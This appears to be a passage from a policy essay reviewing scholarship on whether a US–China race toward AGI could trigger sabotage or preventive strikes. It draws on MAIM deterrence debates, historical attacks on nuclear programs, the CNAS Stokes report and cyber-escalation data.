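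*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises a deeper problem in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gave in to the threat of sabotage would lose its AI program, which is about what it would lose if it ignored the threat and was attacked. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that refrains from attacking keeps everything it already has.

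Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, a serious attempt costs 10, and not trying is worth nothing. If sabotage would stop the attempt with probability s, the expected value of trying is 100(1 − s) − 10. The government should try unless sabotage is at least 90 percent likely to work. If sabotage is 60 percent likely to work, the threat deters the government only if successful sabotage brings a further loss of at least 50.

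Scholars distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that it would fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to leave the rival worse off even if it succeeds. Abecassis concludes that MAIM starts as denial but would probably need punishment to work, which means attacking targets outside the AI project, a step he considers far more dangerous. In the example, the extra loss of 50 might represent the loss of a power grid or a naval base.

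Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. Threats against the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, might steer it toward safer ones. If it hardened its data centers, refused to negotiate and ignored limited attacks, other states would have good evidence of its intentions before they considered anything more severe. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state expecting such a response would make an all-out bid for dominance.

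Some of that evidence would be ambiguous. An aggressor would want underground data centers and stronger defenses, but a government would also build them if it had read that its rivals planned to sabotage it.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and colleagues propose the intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems design their own successors, as the main threshold. Governments could name this specific activity in advance, and Hendrycks expects it to take months and to be visible to outsiders.

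Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could draw the line. If a recursion took only days or weeks to produce a decisive weapon, the rival might not detect it and act in time. The recursion also has no obvious starting point, because AI already helps with AI research and its share of the work can grow gradually until no person is needed. A government could exploit this by "salami slicing", or advancing in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

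Moving the line back to the development of dangerous abilities also has problems. Abecassis notes that a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a ban on one would also cover the other. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know even less. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training it.

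He would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which are easier to see and stop. Such a rule would prohibit advanced AI development altogether and delay some of the benefits of AI, a tradeoff he accepts. An early line outlaws much of what companies do every day, but a later one that allows this work may leave a rival too little time to respond.

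Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most forecasts, a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by bringing down the American power grid. Laws often rely on equally loose terms, such as "reasonable", and still affect how people behave.

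The American example also weakens the case for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that possibility before attacking a power plant that supplied an American data center. If vague threats deter attacks on the grid, they also protect the data centers that depend on it.

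### An unclear threshold in a crisis

Suppose Washington believes that Beijing would attack sometime between the day AI does half the research at American companies and the day it does all of it. To be safe, Washington has to keep the share below half. Not knowing exactly what share would trigger an attack makes Washington more cautious, and China would be more cautious for the same reason if its own companies were close to such a breakthrough.

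Beijing, by contrast, does not know how much of the research is already done by AI. If it cannot tell 40 percent from 90 percent, it may decide that waiting for better evidence is too dangerous. The state developing AI is held back by uncertainty about where the line is, but its rival is pushed to act sooner if it cannot tell whether that line has been crossed. Which effect is stronger depends on how well the two governments can observe each other and whether the state developing AI can show that it has stopped.

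A confrontation over Taiwan would make restraint harder. Each government would want its best models for the coming fight and would be less willing to pause their development. Each would also be hunting for the other's hackers, so both would lose some of the intelligence they need to judge each other's progress. Delaney notes that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. In the formula above, W is only the extra cost of the attack, which is lower if the two countries are already at war.

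Arnold fears a "preemptive spiral", in which each side expects to be attacked if it appears close to superintelligence, and so attacks first. But destroying Chinese AI clusters would do little to protect American ones, as the threshold model showed. Both projects could be destroyed without either side gaining a lead.

The spiral is more plausible if the sabotage depends on access that the other side may soon discover. Suppose China had a foothold in the network of an American training cluster and thought defenders were about to find it. It would have to use the foothold now or perhaps lose its only way to stop the project without missiles. That pressure would add to its motive to prevent a breakthrough, and Beijing might act while the evidence of one was still weak.

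### What Beijing and Washington would have to decide

MAIM works only if a government is willing to carry out its threat and the rival prefers yielding to fighting back. The four-step version barely addresses these political decisions. Delaney makes both explicit and gives his own estimate for each part of the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the state that threatens sabotage.

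| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

These are one researcher's guesses, but they help show where the argument is weakest. If the first premise were certain, the total would rise only to 36 percent, while certainty about either of the others would raise it to 42 percent. The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. For every three cases in which MAIM slows the race, there would be two in which China attacks and the dispute continues, perhaps as a war.

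Even the 25 percent includes cases in which China has to attack before the United States yields, so it is not an estimate of peaceful deterrence alone. Delaney also warns that the premises affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects a violent response, and the United States is less likely to race if it expects China to attack and its own leaders to give in.

China has strong reasons not to attack. American officials might mistake any long-range missile for a nuclear one. Most governments also regard training AI as normal business and bombing a data center as an act of war. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defense. They expect opinion to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and point out that nuclear deterrence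 would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

It is equally uncertain whether the United States would yield. Delaney thinks that American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance, and that China would probably agree to limit its own AI in return. But American leaders might fear looking weak at home, or might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" with little result. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States protects and hides its AI projects and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed thresholds. If China tried to enforce MAIM while the United States followed this policy, each would be counting on the other to back down.

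### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Several later proposals try to reduce the motive for sabotage or the damage it could do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that rivals' fear of the power AI might give the United States could provoke extreme preventive action, even if AI could never provide that power. They suggest that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Delaney doubts that such a promise could bind a dominant state, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes. As a partial answer, he considers designing American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor without the same rule.

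Two of the three RAND critics of MAIM have since offered alternatives. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make American AI resilient enough to withstand attacks, drawing on the changes that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. The MAIM proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues depends on AI projects remaining easy to sabotage, while both alternatives aim to make sabotage pointless through resilience. But a country whose AI could survive any attack might alarm a rival that had been relying on being able to stop that AI.

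Governments' behavior gives only limited support to the claim that MAIM already describes the world. In April 2025, Abecassis asked why states, apart from imposing export controls, were not visibly using threats or sabotage to stop one another's AI progress. States may not have believed that a decisive breakthrough was close, or they may have been using these methods secretly. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja conceded that building superintelligence was not yet widely seen as a grave escalation. The researchers in this debate work mainly at American and European institutions, and much of their disagreement is about what leaders in Beijing would believe and how much they would risk.

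## What past preemptive wars and attacks on nuclear programs suggest

No government is publicly known to have attacked a data center to stop a rival from building AGI. But leaders have often had to decide whether to strike an army that seemed about to attack them or a reactor that might one day supply a bomb. Most held back, and their reasons are relevant to both fears that AI creates.

### Why preemptive wars have been rare

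In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (1995) tested the belief that mutual fear often starts wars. He called a war preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. The standard list has more than sixty wars between states since 1816, and Reiter found only three that fit his definition: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

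In 1914, Germany's war plan depended on beating France before Russia could bring its full army to the border, so German leaders saw Russia's mobilization as a reason to attack at once. In 1950, American troops were approaching the Chinese border, and Mao Zedong's government expected them to threaten China next. In 1967, Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert and closed the straits leading to Israel's southern port. Israeli aircraft then destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in the first hours of the war.

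Only the Egyptian case closely resembles the problem of parked bombers that worried Wohlstetter. Egypt's aircraft were easy to destroy and could have bombed Israel, so striking first protected Israel as well as weakening Egypt. German and Chinese leaders were reacting to the movement of whole armies rather than a single exposed asset.

Reiter thinks preemptive wars are rare partly because attacking first hurts a state politically. On the morning of October 6, 1973, Israel expected to be attacked that day, and its chief of staff wanted to bomb Syria first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because Israel would need American help and might not get it if Israel fired first. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon.

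Meir's decision is hard to explain by the military balance alone. By that measure, a government that is almost certain it will be attacked should strike first if going first helps at all. In the threshold formula, Meir must have judged that B was lower than S, meaning that losing American support would hurt Israel more than the air strike would help it.

China could face a similar choice over Taiwan. Firing missiles at data centers in Texas might slow American image analysis, but it would also end any American hesitation about fighting for the island. The United States would also have a reason to wait. It would need bases in Japan, and a Japanese government would find it harder to offer them if the United States had fired first.

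Reiter also found that the attackers in his three cases had other motives. German leaders feared Russia's long-term growth as well as its mobilization. If fear of an imminent attack rarely starts a war on its own, a crisis is more worrying when a government also believes it is losing the AI race.

### Objections to Reiter's count

Historians dispute the three cases. Many put more weight on Germany's preventive motive in 1914 than on its preemptive one. Menachem Begin, who had been a minister during the 1967 war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in the Sinai did not prove that Egypt was about to attack. But a count of wars misses preemptive attacks that widened an existing war. Germany invaded Norway in 1940 partly because Hitler expected Britain to get there first.

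The low number of preemptive wars also doesn't show how likely war is in any one crisis. Only three of more than sixty wars were preemptive, or fewer than one in twenty. Estimating the risk per crisis would require counting the crises in which both sides had much to gain from striking first. Three wars in 300 such crises would imply a risk of 1 percent per crisis, while three in 30 would imply 10 percent, which is alarming for a crisis between nuclear powers.

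The United States spent heavily on submarines and hardened missile silos because its strategists feared a first strike, and those forces may be one reason no such strike came. AI clusters have had no comparable investment in protection, which weakens the long peace between nuclear powers as evidence that the clusters are safe from attack.

Another doubt about Reiter's explanation is that it applies less well to cyberattacks than to missile strikes on data centers. Meir held back because everyone would have known who had fired first. A government that disabled a port's computers and denied it might expect to avoid most of the blame, at least for the few days that mattered.

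### When governments attack nuclear programs

Attacks on nuclear programs offer more evidence about prevention. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They tested statistically how these pairs of countries differed from others.

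States were more likely to attack a country's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, when the two countries had fought before, when the country with the program was highly autocratic, or when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states will accept serious consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would gravely threaten them. Including plans that leaders rejected gave them more cases, but their results may therefore explain why leaders consider an attack better than why they order one.

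From the American point of view, China meets all three conditions: the two countries fought in Korea, China is an autocracy, and their interests diverge over Taiwan and many other issues. But the study covers targets without nuclear weapons, and both China and the United States have them. Its findings suggest that American officials will consider attacking Chinese AI programs, but are much weaker evidence about whether a president would approve an attack.

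American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000) recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. In 1963, the Kennedy administration explored joint action with the Soviet Union against China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. The following year, a State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they preferred a Chinese nuclear test to an unprovoked American strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

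American intelligence had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. An attack on plutonium production might therefore have missed the uranium enrichment that supplied the bomb, even though the targets were large industrial plants. A government trying to identify the Chinese laboratory or cluster closest to AGI would have less evidence.

In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. By then China had a small nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union did not attack, although it was far stronger.

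Unlike Washington and Moscow before it, Israel attacked its rivals' nuclear programs. On June 7, 1981, its aircraft destroyed the unfinished Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Israeli leaders wanted to act before Iraq loaded the fuel, because bombing a working reactor could have spread radiation over the city. In 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, and its silence made it easier for the Syrian government to avoid retaliating.

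Iran's program was larger, more dispersed and partly underground. After Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran replaced them and expanded enrichment. Israel began a bombing campaign on June 13, 2025, and American bombers joined it on June 22, dropping most of their largest bombs on Fordow, a plant under a mountain. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and, with advance warning, a small salvo at an American base in Qatar. By March 2026, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, citing the nuclear program among their reasons. Iran was also hitting commercial data centers in the Gulf.

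| Case | Target | Delay achieved | Retaliation | Did the target state have nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 (the United States considered an attack) | Several plants, not all of them understood | None | None | No |
| China, 1969 (the Soviet Union considered an attack) | Nuclear facilities | None | None | Yes, a small arsenal |
| Iraq, 1981 | One unfinished reactor | Disputed | No direct military response | No |
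| Syria, 2007 | One reactor near completion | Apparently ended the effort | None | No |
| Iran, Stuxnet | Centrifuges at one plant | About six months | Possibly later cyberattacks | No |
| Iran, June 2025 | Several plants, scientists and commanders | American estimates ran from a few months to about two years | Missiles at Israel and a US base | No |
| Iran, 2026 | Nuclear sites within a much wider war | Not yet clear | Missiles and drones across the region | No |

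Israel and the United States both had nuclear weapons, and the states they attacked had none. Iraq did attack a nuclear power's facility during the 1991 Gulf War, when it fired missiles toward Israel's reactor at Dimona without damaging it. But the war was already under way, and Israel had had nuclear weapons for more than two decades, so Iraq was not trying to stop it from getting them.

How long an attack delays a nuclear program depends on more than the physical damage. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argued that Iraq had no firm program to build a bomb before the Israeli attack and that Saddam Hussein began a determined secret one afterwards. If she is right, destroying the reactor increased the long-term danger. Syria, by contrast, had depended on North Korean help for its reactor and apparently never tried again.

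Iran had its own engineers and made its own centrifuges, so it could rebuild. Inspectors also lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The United States and China are far more like Iran than Syria. Their engineers would survive the loss of a data center, and copied model weights would be easier to hide than uranium.

### What would push a government toward attacking an AGI project

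In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash apply the theory of preventive war to AGI. They leave the technical forecasts to others and ask how rapid progress would affect relations between states. In their framework, the four beliefs that matter most are about how far AGI will shift the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by attacking, and whether a serious conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

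The pressure to strike first is strongest when leaders expect a shift in power to be large, fast and lasting. A large advantage that arrives over twenty years gives a rival time to copy it, and a sudden advantage that lasts six months may be too brief to exploit. Leaders' expectations also depend on what AI does in practice. If new models keep impressing programmers without changing the results of military exercises, generals may stop believing that the next one will.

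AI facilities are spread across many sites, which makes an attack on them less likely to work. Israel sent a single raid against one reactor, but Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hitting only the leading laboratory would be easier, but its domestic competitors would continue their work.

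The harm an attacker suffers depends on retaliation, and a nuclear-armed victim can retaliate in ways that Iraq and Syria could not. Even retaliation without nuclear weapons could make the attack a mistake. China could respond to the loss of its clusters by striking American bases or clusters in the United States, and each side would fear that the exchange might escalate. A cyberattack looks less dangerous for the attacker, which may make it more tempting, but the victim is also more likely to recover from it.

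A government that believes war is inevitable can be drawn to an attack it would otherwise reject, because it compares attacking with fighting later rather than with peace. If it is convinced that war over Taiwan will come within five years, for example, it weighs fighting now against fighting later, possibly against an enemy with much better AI. Some leaders might conclude that war with China or the United States is inevitable without considering AI at all, and an AI breakthrough could then affect when they chose to fight.

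Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that war is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, pointed out that explaining to politicians how powerful AI may become could help them prepare for it, but could also persuade them that they cannot let a rival have it.

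The nuclear cases fit most of this framework. The American study of 1964 predicted that a Chinese bomb would shift power only modestly, and the United States did not attack the program. Israel expected an Iraqi bomb to threaten its existence, needed to destroy only one building, and faced an enemy with few means of retaliating. Israel and Iraq had also been in a formal state of war since 1948, so Israeli leaders readily believed that a serious conflict was likely.

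The framework explains timing less well. Israel and the United States had worried about Iran's program for two decades before they bombed it. By 2025, Iran's stock of enriched uranium had grown, but Iran was also weaker, because Israel had badly damaged its air defenses and its ally Hezbollah during the previous year. An attack can become less risky for reasons unrelated to the technology that the attacker fears. With AI, a lower risk in attacking might matter as much as a laboratory breakthrough.

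### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. In most discussion of the subject, including MAIM, the attacker is instead the state that is behind.

A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do. It might also be better able to find and disable a rival's project, and more confident that it could manage the response. A state that was behind would have to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast. It could instead put the same effort into catching up or stealing the model.

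Israel's record supports the conclusion. When it attacked Iraq and Syria, Israel had the only nuclear weapons in the Middle East and was trying to preserve that monopoly. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb and knew that the Soviets were working on one. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a speech that the United States might have to start a war to secure the peace. The Truman administration disowned the idea.

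The Soviet Union differed from Iraq in ways that would also apply to China. Its army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe, and American planners doubted that their few atomic bombs would win the war quickly. A preventive war would therefore have been dangerous for the United States even while it alone had nuclear weapons. For China, this implies that the danger of a preventive attack might not end if American companies built AGI first, and could grow as Chinese developers came close to matching them.

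### Stokes's report and the reaction to it

The question reached the newspapers in September 2026. A week earlier, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers how the United States and China might behave as each got closer to it. He does not predict when AGI will arrive.

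CNAS recommends an exercise in which officials would work out what might lead Washington to block a Chinese AGI project, and how. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Bombing appears as an option in a discussion of what a "laggard state" might do, but not in the report's summary.

*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a discussion of how the state that is behind in developing AGI could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that missiles and bombs would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

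Some of the coverage made Stokes sound more eager than this. Wilkins wrote that the United States "could" try sabotage, but TechRadar wrote that Stokes thought it "should". Still, he wants the government to take the option seriously, including strikes before China has AGI. He wants officials to work out which facilities to hit and with which weapons, and to weigh the danger of a general war. At an event on September 3, he added that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such a step.

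William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, called striking data centers over how China might use them later "the height of recklessness." He warned that an attack could start a war between two nuclear powers. He objects to the preventive motive itself, because the attacker would accept a certain and immediate danger to avoid a speculative one.

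Stokes's own analysis gives a president reasons to hesitate before attacking. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because its owner might fail to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost. The report also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that the Chinese AI community is less focused on it than Silicon Valley is. An attack to stop China from reaching AGI first would therefore aim to prevent a monopoly that China may not be seeking and might not be able to use. Such an attack is also the less likely of the two kinds of preventive war that Burdette and Demelash compare.

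Chinese media treated the CNAS study as a threat. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, wrote that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed that Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Asia policy in the White House, co-founded CNAS, and suggested that the think tank's extreme ideas might one day become official policy. The news site 观察者网 (Guancha, 2026), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心*, accused CNAS of citing a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure.

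A newspaper commentary is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, and a think tank's proposed exercise is not American policy. Even when Matthews proposed preventive war as civilian head of the Navy, the idea did not become policy. But published discussion of this kind can affect what the other side builds. A Chinese official who wanted more air defenses around data centers, or a secret site in the mountains, could now cite an American report in support.

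Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, has a different reason for proposing strikes on data centers. In 2023, he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce an international ban on large training runs, whoever broke it. Stokes is concerned about a Chinese lead, but a strike that only let American companies finish first would not address Yudkowsky's fear.

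### Would AI make nuclear weapons a weaker deterrent?

The restraint governments have shown toward nuclear-armed rivals may depend on those rivals' weapons continuing to work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the claims Americans make for racing to superintelligence, including that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to be true against China or Russia, superintelligence would have to arrive very suddenly and stop them from credibly threatening nuclear retaliation.

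Katzke and Futerman argue that if Chinese leaders believed this too, they would see the American project as a threat to China's survival and might risk war to stop it. China might use conventional weapons or cyberattacks in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack "preemptive", though in stricter usage it is preventive. They think non-nuclear options make an attack more likely, because Beijing could expect a milder American response.

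They allow three exceptions. The United States could race without much risk of war if China failed to grasp what superintelligence would mean, if the Americans could keep the project secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. They consider secrecy impractical for a project of this size. The first exception may partly hold now, if Stokes is right about Beijing's priorities, but it would be a poor basis for American security, and American speeches about decisive advantage make it less likely to last.

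The argument shows that anyone who accepts the case for racing should also accept that racing is dangerous, but not that the case is correct. Fearon's argument against a disarming first strike contradicts the central premise of the case for racing. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he also doubts that AGI could produce a perfect defense against surviving missiles. He is more worried that AGI would help small groups make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, or allow mass subversion that weakens societies from within. A strike on a rival's data centers would not protect anyone from those dangers if similar models were available elsewhere.

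Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that mistaken fears of a disarming strike could still make governments "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. In this way, the long-term fears behind preventive war could also encourage preemption. Suppose Beijing worried for several years that American AI would learn to track China's missile launchers. It might not attack during those years. But if a crisis over Taiwan then produced an ambiguous warning of an American attack, Chinese commanders would be less confident that their forces could survive a first strike and would have more reason to act on the warning.

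Governments might also respond to such fears by changing how they control their weapons. The Soviet Union built a system, often called the "dead hand", that could help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation would make retaliation more certain, which deters a deliberate attack, but it would give people less chance to catch a false alarm.

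They raise a second problem, which is that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Each side could overestimate its own strength, and cyberattacks might have secretly weakened one side's forces. Both governments could then enter a war expecting to win. This is a severe form of Fearon's problem of private information, since neither side may know its own strength, let alone the other's. But Rendall and colleagues note that AGI could help monitor agreements and perhaps let states make binding promises, which would ease the commitment problem behind preventive war.

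Researchers disagree about whether a faster AI race would shorten the period of danger or make it more dangerous. Sarah Kreps, writing fifteen years after her study of nuclear programs, argues in a collection by Kreps and colleagues that the greatest risk is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a faster and more transparent race could end that uncertainty sooner. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, objects that speed leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. He also warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

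Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency, which a fast race may destroy because each competitor would have more to hide. The cases of Iraq and Iran also suggest that clear information does not always reassure a rival. Israel knew where Osirak was and roughly when Iraq would fuel it, and chose the date of its attack partly on that basis.

### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Nuclear programs have physical markers that AI lacks. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a country has enriched it, and physicists can say about how much a bomb requires. Nobody can say what quantity of chips or what test score would make a model a decisive weapon. A president deciding whether to attack would rely on both intelligence reports and a disputed theory of what AI can do.

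An AI cluster may also serve hospitals, banks and millions of paying customers, whereas most citizens would not notice if their country shut an enrichment plant. Most states have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so a state that attacks a nuclear program can at least claim to be enforcing a rule. No such rule forbids training a powerful model. A state that attacked an AI cluster would therefore probably face more diplomatic hostility than Israel did after it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when even the United States voted to condemn the raid.

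The most important difference between these cases and AI clusters is when the opportunity to attack ends. Israel could bomb Iraq in 1981 because Iraq did not yet have nuclear weapons, which would have made an attack too dangerous. Each nuclear program moved toward a date after which prevention would be close to impossible, and that date gave the attacker a reason to hurry. The United States and China passed that date when they first tested nuclear weapons, in 1945 and 1964. If either wanted to destroy the other's AI clusters, it would have to attack a nuclear-armed country. The Soviet Union declined to do that to China in 1969, when China's arsenal was far smaller than either country's is now.

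## What the records of cyber conflict show about escalation

Preemptive wars and raids on nuclear programs are rare, but states often break into one another's networks, so researchers have hundreds of cases to study. In 2017, senior American intelligence and military officials warned Congress that rivals with cyber weapons might attack preemptively in a crisis because "both sides would have an incentive to strike first". Borghard and Lonergan (*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, 2019) quoted this warning and asked why no cyber conflict had yet escalated if cyberspace is so dangerous.

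### Counting incidents between rivals

The best-known record is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness, Benjamin Jensen and several colleagues built from public sources. It covers pairs of states with a long history of hostility and leaves out ordinary crime. One incident may include many linked intrusions. For each incident, the researchers record the attacker, target, method and aim, and rate the severity from 1 (probing a network) to 10 (mass deaths).

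The second version of the dataset lists 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. Of these, 61 percent were spying, 28 percent were simple disruption, such as blocking a website, and about 11 percent were attempts to damage or destroy systems. The researchers rated no incident above 6 for severity, and fewer than 3 percent won a concession from the victim.

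Valeriano and Jensen used an earlier version, with 272 operations from 2000 to 2016, to study retaliation in their paper for the Cato Institute. For each operation, they looked for the most severe cyber response by the victim within a year. The table groups their counts by whether that response was weaker than, equal to or stronger than the original operation.

| Severity of the operation | Operations | No cyber response | Weaker | Equal | Stronger |
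|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 59 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 101 | 79 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 52 | 30 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **272** | **184** | **19** | **39** | **30** |

Victims gave a stronger response to 11 percent of all operations. Such responses make up about a third of the cases in which the victim responded at all, though Valeriano and Jensen call them rare. Of the 30 stronger responses, 17 were only one step up the scale. Nearly all 30 followed mild operations, and only one of the 67 operations rated 4 or higher drew a stronger response.

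These figures could overstate escalation, because a victim's most severe operation in the following year may have had nothing to do with the original one, or understate it, because they leave out sanctions, criminal charges and military force. Victims responded to 17 of the 35 operations that aimed to damage systems, but to only 41 of the 148 that aimed to spy. A first strike would aim to damage systems, and operations of that type were the rarest and the most likely to bring a response.

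The number of incidents depends heavily on how an incident is defined. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* lists 3,416 between 2000 and 2024, partly because it includes politically motivated attacks by groups that no government controls. More incidents don't necessarily mean escalation, since a government could double its attacks on a rival's websites without making war more likely. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) points out that researchers often use the number or severity of incidents as a substitute for escalation, and rarely measure escalation itself by transparent rules.

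### Whether hacking affects the fighting

Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, studied wars already under way in eastern Ukraine and Syria. For Ukraine, they compared roughly 1,800 cyberattacks with about 26,000 military events. They classified some reports of violence by hand and used those to train a program that sorted the rest. They built a statistical model in which each side's cyber and military attacks on a given day could depend on both sides' attacks over the preceding days. If hacking drove the fighting, a rise in cyberattacks would help predict a change on the battlefield soon afterwards.

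Kostyuk and Zhukov found that cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting in Ukraine or Syria, which is good evidence against the idea that routine hacking makes a war more violent. The fighting also had little effect on the cyberattacks, since hackers on both sides in Ukraine had difficulty responding to events on the battlefield.

The study of cyberattacks in Ukraine is weaker evidence about a first strike, because it measures average effects over a long war. A single cyberattack that cut an army's communications for six hours on the first morning could have mattered more than all the others together, yet it would barely have changed an average over hundreds of days. Many of the attacks in the data also only blocked or defaced websites.

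### Why states have held back

Borghard and Lonergan offered four reasons for the lack of escalation, and developed their argument in a book, *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* (Lonergan and Lonergan, 2023). (Borghard now publishes as Erica Lonergan.)

A victim that wants to retaliate forcefully may have no suitable cyber weapon ready. A pilot can drop the same bomb on a hangar or a factory, but malicious code often works only on particular systems. WannaCry, malware that the US government attributed to North Korea, hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, almost all of them running an older version of Windows. Power companies and armed forces often use custom equipment, and many keep their most important networks off the internet.

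Cyberattacks also have uncertain and usually limited effects, so retaliating with one may achieve little. It can also end useful spying, because an intruder who causes damage usually reveals their access. Finally, a cyberattack rarely does enough harm for leaders to consider missiles a reasonable response.

These reasons explain everyday restraint well, but the first could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose Beijing has footholds in the computer networks of American ports, while Washington has few comparable footholds in China and cannot gain more within a week. Washington's inability to retaliate in kind would keep a cyber exchange small, but it would also give Beijing less reason to fear a cyber response if it struck first.

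The limited effects of cyberattacks are a better reason to expect restraint in a crisis, because a government gains little by using them first. Valeriano and Jensen, who also emphasize this explanation, found that only 11 of the 272 operations won even a temporary concession, and in all 11 the attacker also used other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats. But cyberattacks can still be useful for delaying ships by two days, even if they rarely force concessions.

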